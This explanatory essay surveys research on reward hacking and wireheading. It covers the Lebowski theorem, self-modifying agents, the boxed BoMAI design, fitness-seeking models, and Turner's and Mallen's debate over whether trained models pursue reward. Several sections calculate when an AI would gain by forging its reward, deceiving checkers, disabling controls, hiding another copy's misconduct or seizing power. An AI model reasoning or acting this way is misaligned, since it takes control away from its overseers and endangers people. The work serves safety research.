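Cohen and colleagues' agent keeps planning and building after it has forged its reward. Other writers expect an agent that can give itself a perfect reward to do so and then do nothing. The best-known version of this view is the half-joking "Lebowski theorem", named after *The Big Lebowski*, a film whose hero avoids effort. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted, in answer to Bostrom's story of the paperclip maker, that no superintelligent AI will bother with "a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". On this view, a paperclip maker would foresee how much work it would take to turn the universe into paperclips, and would alter itself until it no longer cared about them.

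### Why idleness seems likely

The argument is that an AI can easily fake almost any score used to measure its goal. An AI that scores points for smiles on camera could cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. It could also make the camera transmit a picture of a smile, which is quicker, takes fewer resources and is less likely to start a fight. A more capable AI would find this option sooner, so greater capability would make the catastrophe less likely.

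Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules, is a real example. It sometimes spent the rest of the night doing nothing, and Lenat described it as "dead". Yampolskiy recounts a second incident, in which one of Eurisko's rules only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating without contributing anything. The program didn't try to protect what it had gained in either case. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Eurisko could foresee Lenat coming back in the morning to repair it, so its passivity is weak evidence about an agent that could.

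Some people have proposed that hackable rewards could serve as a safety valve. An AI becomes superintelligent gradually, through training. If it learns to hack its reward partway through, more intelligence can't raise its reward any further, so its development may stop there. If researchers make rewards harder to hack, an AI would have to become more capable before it found a hack, and by then it might be capable enough to be dangerous. If this argument is right, moderate progress in AI safety could be worse than very little.

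Safety researchers probably could not leave open a loophole that lets an AI hack its reward, because companies want systems that do useful work and will fix any loophole that stops that work. The proposal to leave the loophole open also assumes that an AI that has hacked its reward is harmless, which is the point in dispute.

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), which the blog post quotes, contains an early version of Bach's idea. In the novel, a machine clever enough to reflect chooses between doing its task and getting out of it, depending on which is easier. One type of machine plays stupid so that people will leave it in peace for good. That machine isn't entirely idle, because it has to control what people believe about it.

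### The three premises

The argument for idleness depends on three premises:

- The agent can reach whatever determines its reward.
- Hacking the reward is easier than doing the task.
- Once the agent has hacked its reward, it wants nothing more.

The claim about access is plausible for a capable agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that people can see how such exploits would bring reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see it too. But access matters only if the agent wants the reward, and Bostrom's paperclip maker has a goal about the state of the world. Bach's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the paperclip maker he was joking about, unless it would choose to change its goal.

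The claim about difficulty assumes that the agent dislikes effort. In the formal model, effort matters only if it lowers the agent's score, so the agent compares the total reward it expects from each plan. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and honest work earns 0.9 points a step, which is worth 90 points if it continues forever. A quick hack earns 1 point a step, but the operators notice it after 10 steps and switch the agent off, so it is worth only about 9.6 points. The hack would have to go unnoticed for about 230 steps to be worth as much as honest work.

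The agent could do better by working honestly for 50 steps while it prepares a hack that nobody can undo. That plan is worth about 96 points if the preparations are certain to succeed. The agent should therefore compare its task with hacking the reward and keeping it hacked, which could be much harder.

An agent that has forged the maximum reward for one step can still increase its total reward by staying switched on, so it is wrong to claim that it wants nothing more. An agent that forges the maximum reward of 1 at each step and counts the next 100 steps loses 80 points if someone switches it off after 20. This is why Ring and Orseau's reward agent comes to behave like a survival agent. The claim does hold for an agent with nothing left to lose, such as a goal-seeking agent that has already forged its one success.

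Someone who expects the agent to be idle can still reply that it might remove its reason for guarding the reward. If it can change its own program, it could make itself certain that it will survive, or give itself a goal that nothing can stop it from achieving. Either change looks much easier than defending a reward signal against anything that might interfere with it.

### Making itself certain of survival

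Suppose an agent has forged a reward of 1 and cares about its total reward over the next 100 steps. At each step, there is a 1% chance that it permanently loses control of the signal. It could build defences that cut the risk to 0.1%, or it could edit its beliefs so that it thinks the risk is zero. For simplicity, assume neither takes any time.

| Option | Reward the agent expects, by its present beliefs | Reward it will expect straight after the change |
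|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 63 | 63 |
| Build defences | 95 | 95 |
| Make itself certain of survival | 63 at most | 100 |

An ordinary planner uses the middle column. It knows now that the edit would leave the real risk at 1%, so it gains nothing from the edit. The edit could also do harm, because the planner's later self would see no reason to avoid a danger it might otherwise have escaped. The planner therefore builds the defences.

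An agent that values its own future confidence aims to expect a high reward, whether or not the reward will come, so it edits its beliefs. Afterwards it sees no danger and has no reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. This agent best fits Bach's theorem.

Designers trying to stop an agent from falsifying its observations could build a self-deceiving agent by accident if they based its reward on its beliefs. If the reward at each later step depends on whatever the agent believes at that step, the agent can earn more by arranging to believe good news.

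Even an agent that values confidence might take precautions before editing its beliefs. Suppose it values its confidence at each of the next 100 steps, not just right after the edit. It can't be confident after someone has switched it off. It still understands this before the edit, so it has a reason to make itself safe before removing its fears, much like the goal-seeking agent that looks for a safe place before it blinds itself. An agent that values confidence would edit its beliefs immediately only if it cared mainly about the next few steps, or if becoming safe were too difficult.

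### Choosing a goal that every outcome satisfies

The agent could instead rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can choose its utility function for the next step as part of each action. In the paper's example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type a command in place of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

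Whether the agent would type the command depends on how it scores the future. Suppose it gets one point for each game it wins. It expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its goal, but only 5 if it stops caring about chess.

| Agent | How it scores the future | Keeps its goal | Types the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at each later step | 60 | 100 |
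| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if the command would not change how it plays | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking into account how the command would change its play | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan can beat doing so, because the agent then scores 1 at every later step. The ignorant agent is indifferent to typing it and so could damage itself by accident, while the realistic agent refuses to type it.

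The proof about the realistic agent works by contradiction. Suppose the agent changed itself into a version that would act worse, by its original goal, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so this change would lower its expected score, and an agent that plans perfectly would not make it. Hibbard had already shown that at least one of the best policies leaves the agent unmodified. The new proof shows that none of the best policies makes a harmful change, though they may make harmless ones, such as calculating faster.

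The realistic agent, like a current-RF agent, could still forge its input. If its goal is reward, forging the input serves its current goal. A realistic reward maximiser therefore hacks its reward but refuses to adopt a goal that any outcome would satisfy.

The hedonistic agent does make that change. Everitt and colleagues describe two possible outcomes but don't work out the conditions for each. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards. In a milder one, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Two simple cases show what the difference could depend on.

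In one case, the agent applies its new utility function to every possible future, including futures in which someone restores the old function or cuts the power. Every future then scores the same, so the agent has no reason to pursue or defend anything. It might do nothing, but it might also do anything else, since a harmful action scores as well as a harmless one.

In the other case, the agent still adds up the scores it will actually get at each later step. With γ at 0.99, the constant goal is worth 100 points if it lasts forever. If a technician restores the old goal after 10 steps, and the agent then scores 0.5 a step, the total falls to about 55. If the technician instead switches the agent off for good after 10 steps, and every later step counts as 0, the total is about 9.6. The agent has changed its goal but not its rule for adding up later scores, so it has to protect the new goal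 as it would protect a forged reward.

If this agent discarded the adding rule too, it would stop caring about later scores and would let the technician restore the old goal. If it foresees this, its present rule gives it a reason to keep the rule.

Yampolskiy doubts that present goals offer so much protection. He suggests that an agent that fully understands its design may realise that its overall goal is to fulfil goals in general, and use this as a loophole to choose easier ones. That describes a hedonistic agent, but a realistic agent could understand the same fact and still give switching to easier goals a low score.

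His stronger objection is that no real agent can predict perfectly what a change to itself will do. If it judges such changes with 99% accuracy, the chance of at least one mistake is 63% after 100 decisions and over 99% after 500. Yampolskiy imagines a superintelligence that makes trillions of decisions a second and goes wrong as soon as someone turns it on.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the agent keeps considering risky changes and that its mistakes are independent. A cautious agent could reject every change it didn't understand, and then most of its mistakes would be missed improvements. Not every bad change would make the agent idle, but one that did would be unusually hard for it to reverse, because it would no longer try. An agent that often changed itself at random might therefore end up idle without choosing to.

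Agents may also have good reasons to rewrite their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI might do so to become better at cooperating and bargaining. For example, it could give itself a real desire to keep its promises, so that others would trust it. But a goal that every outcome satisfies would not help, because the agent would be equally content to break its word.

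### What the agent gives up in the simpleton gambit

A reward maximiser would also choose to become inert if it believed the offer in Orseau and Ring's simpleton gambit. The environment in their companion paper can read the agent's program, so it can check whether the agent has become a simpleton and reward it accordingly, but the agent has to make the change itself.

According to Yampolskiy's summary of Orseau and Ring's results, goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents, like reward maximisers, will modify their own programs under pressure from the environment if that brings them more utility. Only the survival agent is certain not to modify itself.

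The gambit shows that a reward maximiser preserves its intelligence only while it needs that intelligence to get reward. Once something else guarantees the reward, the agent can give up its intelligence.

This offer gives the strongest argument that the agent would be idle, because a capable reward maximiser would deliberately make itself inert. But the offer has to be reliable, since a simpleton cannot complain, bargain or defend itself if the rewards stop. The safer the agent has already made itself, the surer it must be before accepting. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at each of the next 100 steps if the offer is genuine, and nothing if it is false. An agent that expects a total of 63 from forging its reward should accept only if it is more than 63% sure that the offer is genuine. If its defences have already raised the expected total to 95, it has to be more than 95% sure.

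The agent might also arrange the guarantee itself by building, before it became inert, a second system whose only goal was to keep the first one's reward at 1. The first agent would then sit idle, apparently confirming Bach's view, while the second acquired power supplies and kept people away from the hardware. The second system need not have any input-based goal, because the reward it protects belongs to another machine.

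Ring and Orseau's reward agent can get the maximum reward while staying intelligent, and it does better to stay intelligent unless something else guarantees that reward. So the gambit also doesn't show that an agent would become a simpleton whenever it could hack its reward.

### Why idle systems would not stay in use

Even if most self-deceiving agents were idle, people would not keep them running for long. Yampolskiy observes that nobody would have reason to fund machines that took counterfeit rewards and ignored their orders. Developers would switch such a machine off and either repair it or build another. Lenat repaired Eurisko by moving the code that evaluated its success out of the part the program could modify.

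Developers who discard systems that appear idle remove obvious wireheading, but they could easily miss the hidden kind. Some of the systems that stay in use may have no access to their reward, and some may care about the task itself. Others may have hacked their reward and kept working to avoid detection, or may be waiting until they can hack it safely.

Suppose each new system has a 90% chance of becoming visibly idle, a 9% chance of working as intended, and a 1% chance of secretly hacking its reward and protecting the hack. Developers discard every idle system and try again. On average they discard nine before keeping one. The one they keep has a 10% chance of secretly hacking its reward, up from 1% for each new system.

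The figures are made up and don't account for developers learning from their failures. Nine idle machines would show developers, with little harm done, that something was wrong with the reward. This warning is the strongest part of the safety-valve proposal, and developers could improve the odds by using it to change their systems' goals. But if they only blocked the easiest hack each time, the next system to succeed would have to be better at hacking. The safety valve may delay a dangerous system and reveal the problem early, but it can't make the last system in the series safe.

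An agent that understands that developers switch off visibly idle machines also has a reason not to become idle, because it would lose all its future reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that if human enforcement stands between an agent and its goal, the agent has an incentive to modify the enforcement process. For a reward maximiser, that could mean deceiving the people who check its work or disabling their controls. An agent that doesn't care about being switched off has no such incentive, but it is also the easiest for developers to replace.

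Competition between AI systems could have a similar effect. Yampolskiy suggests that machines that avoid wireheading would win limited resources and keep improving, while those that wirehead would stagnate. He thinks this is likely for systems of human ability or below. A superintelligence with no rivals could wirehead without being overtaken, and nobody could replace it, whether it then sat idle or kept strengthening its defences.

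## When a reward-seeking agent would settle for less than control

Ring and Orseau's reward agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, so it always has more reward to lose. If the thermostat's reward agent instead counted only the points it receives before midnight, then at 11 p.m. it would have one hour of forged readings to protect. A technician who planned to peel off the tape in the morning wouldn't threaten its reward, and neither would an order to delete it at 12:01. The agent would still have a reason to stay switched on and guard the dial, but only until midnight, and it would gain nothing by starting a defence it couldn't finish by then.

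An impatient agent gives distant rewards very little weight, while an agent with a deadline ignores any reward that comes after it. This difference matters most if rewards can grow without limit, because the impatient agent may then care mainly about the distant future.

### A room where the episode ends at the door

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) and present it as an exception to instrumental convergence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges, and the agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer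 ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then the agent has received all the reward it cares about, so it has no use for power outside. The design needs both the room and the deadline. An agent that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to do something outside that would raise its reward in those episodes. An agent that had a deadline but also an internet connection might seize its reward channel before the episode ended.

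Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to keep the operator from leaving early and to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving.

The computer's memory is a more serious weakness. The agent cannot rule out from past rewards that its reward is the number stored there. If it believed this, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would eventually overwrite the number.

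Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore change the agent's starting weights. Each explanation of the agent's observations may use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode, and its starting weight includes the factor

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, ten extra cells cut an explanation's weight to about a thousandth. Memory is free between episodes, so an explanation can save cells by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and working out what happened there afterwards. An explanation in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events during the episode, which takes more memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* extends the penalty to the number of internal states a program has, because doubling that number is equivalent to adding a cell of memory.

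They prove that the agent will probably, in the end, stop using explanations in which its effects on the outside world can change its reward. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The true environment is among those the agent considers. This requires an agent that can simulate the whole world, so nobody could build it.
- Any accurate explanation of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one.
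- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

The assumption about memory has little direct support. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do not claim to settle the matter, but as preliminary evidence they looked at neural networks that had performed well on ten standard control tasks. The networks for larger tasks tended to be larger, from 20 units wide for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. This suggests that bigger environments take more memory to model, but it doesn't show that every dangerous explanation takes more memory than the true one.

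They propose making the room a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and an outer metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, including the operator. They also consider whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

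The proof also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it has learned enough. They argue informally that the agent would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. They suggest it could easily learn this during the episodes in which a human mentor chooses its actions.

### Three things a trained model might want

Developers of language models do not work in sealed rooms, and they cannot write a deadline directly into a model's goals. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen considers models that come out of training wanting reward, reinforcement or deployment for its own sake. He calls them fitness-seekers and describes several idealised types, though he expects real models to have more mixed motives.

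| Type | What it wants | How long it has a reason to survive | When a takeover would help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high reward for the current episode | Until that reward is final | If it can finish within the episode or get help from other episodes |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Strong reinforcement of its current action | Until the rewards that count towards that action are final | If other actions will help |
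| Deployment-influence seeker | To be the model that does the work in deployment | Throughout deployment | If nobody could replace it afterwards |

An episode here is the set of actions that share one reward, so it isn't always a single conversation. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the work and the checking are two episodes. Several conversations that contribute to one reward are a single episode. In *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period that training pushes a model to care about, which may differ from what developers casually call an episode.

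For an agent that wants reward on the episode, whether a takeover is worth considering depends largely on how long the episode lasts. If the agent receives its reward after building one piece of software, it is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone first. If it thinks of its whole deployment as one episode, it has much more time to act and more reward at stake. Once its reward is final, the agent loses nothing if developers withdraw it from deployment.

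The return-on-the-action seeker is named after an action's return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Many training methods use this return to set how strongly they reinforce the action.

Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of a task. All the actions then have the same return, so an agent that wants return behaves like one that wants reward on the episode. Ordinary discounting does not create conflict between actions either, because the plan that is best for one action is still best for the next. Actions conflict only when training scores them by different standards, for example if developers add a separate approval score for each action. An action that began a takeover might then lose approval immediately and depend on later actions to make up for it. Mallen thinks a return-seeking agent trained this way might be safer, because it could hardly take over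 the world in a single action.

The deployment-influence seeker resembles Ring and Orseau's survival agent. It wants its present patterns of thinking to keep shaping what the model does, and it will give up reward to stay in use. It shares this with a schemer, a model that cooperates with its training to serve a long-term goal. Mallen distinguishes the two mainly by time horizon. The influence seeker cares about being selected now or through the coming deployment, while a schemer may care about outcomes decades later.

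### Why most of them are easier to live with

In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026), Mallen argues that most fitness-seekers are less dangerous than schemers, partly because they take few resources to satisfy. A schemer may need control of the world's resources, but if an agent wants a high score on its current task, people can give it that score and remain in charge.

Separate copies of a reward-seeker also do not share a goal, because each cares only about its own reward. One would report another if that earned it more reward, whereas two copies of a schemer that want the same future have a reason to help each other. A reward-seeker has no reason to sabotage work on future models, since it gains nothing from their freedom.

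Fitness-seekers also tend to reveal themselves. A schemer can wait for years, but an agent with a short episode has to act before the episode ends, and it may not care about being caught later. Developers could test for this by honestly offering a model full control over its own training on an isolated computer. In theory, a reward-on-the-episode seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew that developers would then withdraw it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* makes the same prediction and adds that agents that want reward beyond the current episode are "essentially schemers".

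These advantages are weakest for the deployment-influence seeker. It would refuse the offer to keep its aims hidden, and it might hide another copy's misconduct if exposure could get them both withdrawn. It would also be hard to satisfy if it wanted to do a company's most important work. Even a reward-seeker might refuse the offer if it thought the test was a trick and developers would step in before it received the reward.

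### Cooperation and takeover compared

Suppose an agent values each year of full reward equally, up to some final year. If it cooperates with people, it receives full reward in the first year, but has a 2% chance of permanently losing the reward before each following year. If it tries to take over, it has a 10% chance of failing immediately and getting nothing. Otherwise its reward is almost perfectly safe, and the table omits the small remaining risk.

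| Years the agent cares about | Expected reward-years from cooperation | Expected reward-years from takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 2.70 |
| 11 | 9.96 | 9.90 |
| 12 | 10.76 | 10.80 |
| 30 | 22.73 | 27.00 |

Over three years, cooperation is worth 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² = 2.94 reward-years, and takeover is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Takeover is worth less because the agent would accept a 10% risk of losing everything at the start to avoid a 2% yearly risk that has little time to accumulate. Over 12 years or more, takeover is worth more, because the risk of relying on people keeps accumulating and the risk of takeover occurs only once.

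The year when takeover becomes the better choice depends heavily on the invented figures. Cooperation would remain better until year 43 if people could cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, or until year 80 if the takeover failed half the time. An agent with a one-week episode and a single reward at the end would face a risk of only about 0.04% from cooperating, so takeover would be better only if it failed less often than that.

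The example also assumes that cooperation earns the full reward, but an agent with a hard job will often get less. If honest work earned only 0.8 a year, takeover would be the better choice from the first year, however short the agent's horizon. The example also leaves out the time a takeover would need, and the agent might earn little during it. It gives the agent only two options, although a hidden backup of the reward channel might provide most of the same safety at less risk. The agent may also misjudge its chances.

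The agent could also wait. Suppose that in two years it will be capable enough to cut its chance of failure from 10% to 2%. If it cares about 30 years of reward, cooperating for two years and then taking over is worth 28.3 reward-years, more than either column of the table. During those two years, it would behave just like an agent content to cooperate permanently.

### Why a very capable one might take control anyway

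As an agent becomes more capable, a takeover becomes less likely to fail, so even a small risk from cooperating can be enough to make takeover the better option. Mallen calls this "outcome enforcement". The agent may want something that people could easily provide, but people are unpredictable and might be in the middle of upheavals caused by AI, so force could be more reliable. He shares some of the scepticism that an agent with such a modest goal would directly seek control of the whole world. He is more confident that an agent that could easily take over would be at high risk of doing so, if it was still a fitness-seeker by then.

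The lack of a shared goal may not prevent this, because selfish agents can still bargain. But such bargains can fail, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver after reaching town. Once there, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay, and a driver who foresees this will not stop. Similarly, if each action is chosen only for its own reward, an agent that has seized the reward system has no reason to reward the earlier actions that helped. The agent might also leave the risks to other actions if it expected the current one to get a share of the reward regardless.

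Mallen thinks these obstacles could easily be overcome. Whoever controls the reward system can reward every helper using almost no resources, so even a slight concern for the others, or a habit of keeping bargains that take little to honor, would be enough. For the same reason, an ambitious AI or a person seeking power could promise the agent a perfect score in return for help against its developers. The promise would be believable if whoever made it seemed likely to win.

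Changes in training could also make the episode longer. Developers may want to train a model on its real work because it has been cutting corners there. If they reward each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model may come to treat that deployment as a single episode. All its actions would then serve the same goal, and it could coordinate them to undermine control.

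Early detection also doesn't ensure that developers remove the motive. They might instead train the model against the misconduct they have seen, which could favour models that are more patient or better at hiding misconduct. Mallen thinks repeated rounds of this could turn conspicuous reward-seekers into influence seekers or schemers. Competition between companies makes developers more likely to train this way, because the alternative may be to delay a useful product. Detection still gives developers a chance to stop or change their methods, which they wouldn't have with a schemer that showed no warning signs.

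### Why short-term motives might not last

A motive that made sense in training may no longer do so once training ends. For example, a model that has learned to want reward on the current episode might see strong evidence that its developers are no longer training it. It could then act as if it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or reflect on what it really wants. Mallen thinks the result of such reflection would be hard to predict.

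He also thinks it would tend to favour long-term goals. An agent with a goal for the next century has a reason to protect that goal and persuade others to adopt it, while an agent that wants reward today has little reason to care what it will want next month. The agent with the long-term goal could spread it to other copies of the model through shared notes, memory files or messages, so the goal may need to arise only once. If a million copies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of developing such a goal, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%.

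Similarly, once a deployment-influence seeker is securely deployed and can't gain much more influence soon, a slight concern for its influence in later years may affect its decisions more. Covering up a minor offence could also lead a reward-seeker towards larger plans, because each lie gives it more to hide.

This part of the argument is mostly speculative. Mallen notes that agents with long-term goals may not always have the most reason to shape future motives, since doing so also has short-term effects. Training during deployment could make drift less likely, because the model would have a clear reward to pursue and would lose reward if its behaviour changed much. But this kind of training could also make the episode longer.

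### Giving the agent what it wants

If an agent wants something that people can easily provide, they can offer it in return for cooperation. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith calls this "rewarding cooperation", which means improving the AI's best option other than going rogue. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, also by Mallen, compares such a want to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

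He imagines a model named Alex that would not trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any plan with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. Alex wants developers to run a training update with that reward, but doesn't care whether they ever use the updated copy. So they can give Alex its reward after every task and keep using the original model. They would withhold the reward only if they caught Alex undermining their control, and could add a small bonus for good work.

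To find the right payment for a real model, Mallen suggests offering it a choice between a certain payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. Developers would adjust the payment until the model was indifferent. Let U be the value of the payment as a fraction of the best cheap outcome, which is 0.99 here, and let c be the model's confidence that developers will keep their promise. If the model wants only things that people can cheaply provide, it should cooperate as long as

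chance of a successful takeover < U × c

If the model is 95% confident in the promise, it cooperates unless its chance of successfully rebelling is above about 94%. If it is 60% confident, it rebels at a 60% chance of success. Even a generous promise therefore does little to deter an agent that doubts it. In the example with yearly rewards, a believable promise could reduce the 2% risk and delay the year when takeover becomes the better option.

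A model has good reasons to doubt that developers will pay what they promise. Developers control much of what it sees and could plant a false memory that they had always paid. They often deceive models in tests, so the offer could be a test. They might also lose interest in keeping the promise once they no longer needed the model's trust. Mallen recommends that developers pay even in experiments and set up systems that would make it hard to break their promises. Lying might work for a while, but a model that learned during deployment would probably find out.

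Developers also have to know what the model wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of some other cheap thing it preferred, the model generally denied having preferences. That may have been true, or the model may have thought it undesirable to admit to them. If developers withdraw every model that admits to wanting reward, the models still in use will include those that have learned not to admit it.

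Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), by Anders Woodruff and Mallen, proposes giving a model a desire that is easy to satisfy. The model would care about its score on the current task, much as a student might care about deserving a good grade even if the teacher recorded the wrong one. Developers could then satisfy this desire by truthfully telling the model that it would get full marks whatever it did, as long as it did nothing dangerous. This would work only if the model believed them and its desire didn't change as it reflected or learned. *Early-stage empirical work on spillway motivations* reports some early success in reducing cheating with this method.

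The proposal could also backfire. Teaching a model that it may seek a score could make it cheat more often, and a model sure of getting full marks might stop trying. Mallen thinks a little more training might get it trying again, but might also teach it to want more than developers could easily give.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI would probably have many preferences. If even one is insatiable, the AI as a whole is insatiable, even if people satisfy all the others. For example, a person who has enough oxygen may still want to go on improving the world.

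Mallen accepts that once an agent's easily satisfied wants are met, an ambitious one could drive its behavior. But the agent could still lose what it has been given. Suppose it values the easily satisfied wants at 90 points and an ambitious goal at 10, and a successful takeover would secure all 100 while a failed one would leave it with nothing. If people give it nothing, even a slim chance of success makes a takeover worth attempting. If they give it the 90 points, it needs a chance above 90%. Satisfying these wants can therefore deter an insatiable agent while a takeover remains risky. At a 99% chance of success, the agent would attempt a takeover for the last 10 points, and Mallen doesn't expect this approach alone to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

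## Whether trained AI systems have goals of this kind

Ring and Orseau's reward agent pursues reward because they gave it a utility function that adds up rewards. Developers train language models with rewards instead of writing a utility function into them, and researchers disagree about whether this training makes reward a goal of the models.

### What reward does during training

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training a system with reward usually doesn't make it care only about reward. In the training methods he had in mind, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network, rather than something the system collects. The adjustment makes the computations that led to a well-rewarded action more likely to run again in similar situations.

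Suppose a designer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably keeping track of rubbish and bins as it works, so the button strengthens rules such as "if there is a can within reach, grab it". It doesn't strengthen plans about the button unless the robot was already acting on such plans. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it do so more often, but its training has given it no reason to want that. It also has a reason to avoid the button, because a robot that cares about the button will stop clearing up rubbish. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses to rewrite its goal for the same reason.

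Turner argues that training can favour systems that get a lot of reward without making them want reward, just as evolution favoured people who passed on their genes without making that most people's aim. Training also favours systems that want whatever always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, a robot that wants red things will do as well as one that wants reward.

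Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the most rewarding behaviour do not settle the matter either, because they assume that the learner explores thoroughly. A learner that met the proofs' conditions would eventually cross the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. But a person who never tries the drug never comes to crave it, and may avoid it because they know that trying it would make them crave it.

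Turner was writing mainly about methods that adjust behaviour directly, without having the system plan ahead. He accepts that AIXI would pursue its reward, because Hutter defined it that way, but doubts that AIXI tells us much about trained systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, notes that the writer gwern, by contrast, considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The choice of algorithm plausibly matters a good deal, since a program that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward aims at reward in a way that the rubbish robot does not.

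### Does it matter why an agent pursues reward?

Cohen replies with his example of an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar games and can't do well unless it deliberately pursues reward. He doesn't think it matters why the agent does so. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in, and we can likewise work out what follows if an agent tries to maximise its reward.

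One of Cohen's critics answers that an agent might pursue a high score because it likes games or is competitive. The critic also imagines a monk who realises that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuses it, because it would change what he cares about. A player who wants to win and a player who wants a high number will both study the scoreboard, but only the second gains by tampering with it. Cohen's comparison works only while the two motives lead to the same act. So the example of the unfamiliar game shows that a capable agent would use reward as information, but not that it would still treat reward as the measure of success after learning that it could set the number itself.

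Language models weaken one of Turner's original points, which assumed that a system would form its goals before it knew what reward was, as children come to love their friends before they have heard of dopamine. A language model is trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. It may already be reasoning about what will score well, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this. He also worries that models may imitate the clever, reward-seeking AIs in the many stories they were trained on.

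Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce what he calls a reward optimiser, and he has proposed a strict test for one. Given a choice between getting reward without completing its task and completing the task without reward, the system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that passes software tests by writing the expected answers into its program doesn't qualify, because it has exploited a bad rule without trying to influence the signal. When researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its reward, it went on to alter its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, and it is some support, although the model did occasionally alter the function.

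His collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out that an AI that wants something other than reward would probably still want control of the button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. After seizing the button, an AI that wanted reward would keep pressing it, while the rubbish robot would make sure that nobody pressed it and go back to its bins. But both would begin by shutting people out, so an AI's takeover of its reward channel wouldn't show that it has an input-based goal. The difference may also not matter much to the people shut out.

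### Motives that training reinforces

In 2025 Mallen and his colleague Buck Shlegeris argued that there is reason to expect trained systems to seek reward, whether or not they find reward pleasant or important at the start. They treat a trained model as a mixture of computations, each of which pushes it towards certain actions. A computation gains influence if those actions cause training to strengthen it. To judge whether a motive is likely to gain influence, they ask whether training would reinforce it in a model that pursued it competently.

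Suppose developers train a coding model on 100 tasks, five of which have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A model whose goal is to write correct programs scores 95. A model whose goal is reward scores 100, and so does a model whose goal is to pass tests. Training favours the last two over the model the developers intended, but it doesn't favour either of them over the other, because their scores are the same.

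Mallen and Shlegeris find that very different motives can earn full reward. A model might be a fitness-seeker of the kind Mallen describes. It might want something it can bring about only by staying in use, such as paperclips decades from now. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the rater when there is one. But an unfamiliar setting may trigger none of these narrow motives. If the model can still work out what would earn reward there, training will strengthen that general habit. Varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking, but developers who use only a few scoring methods might get a patchwork.

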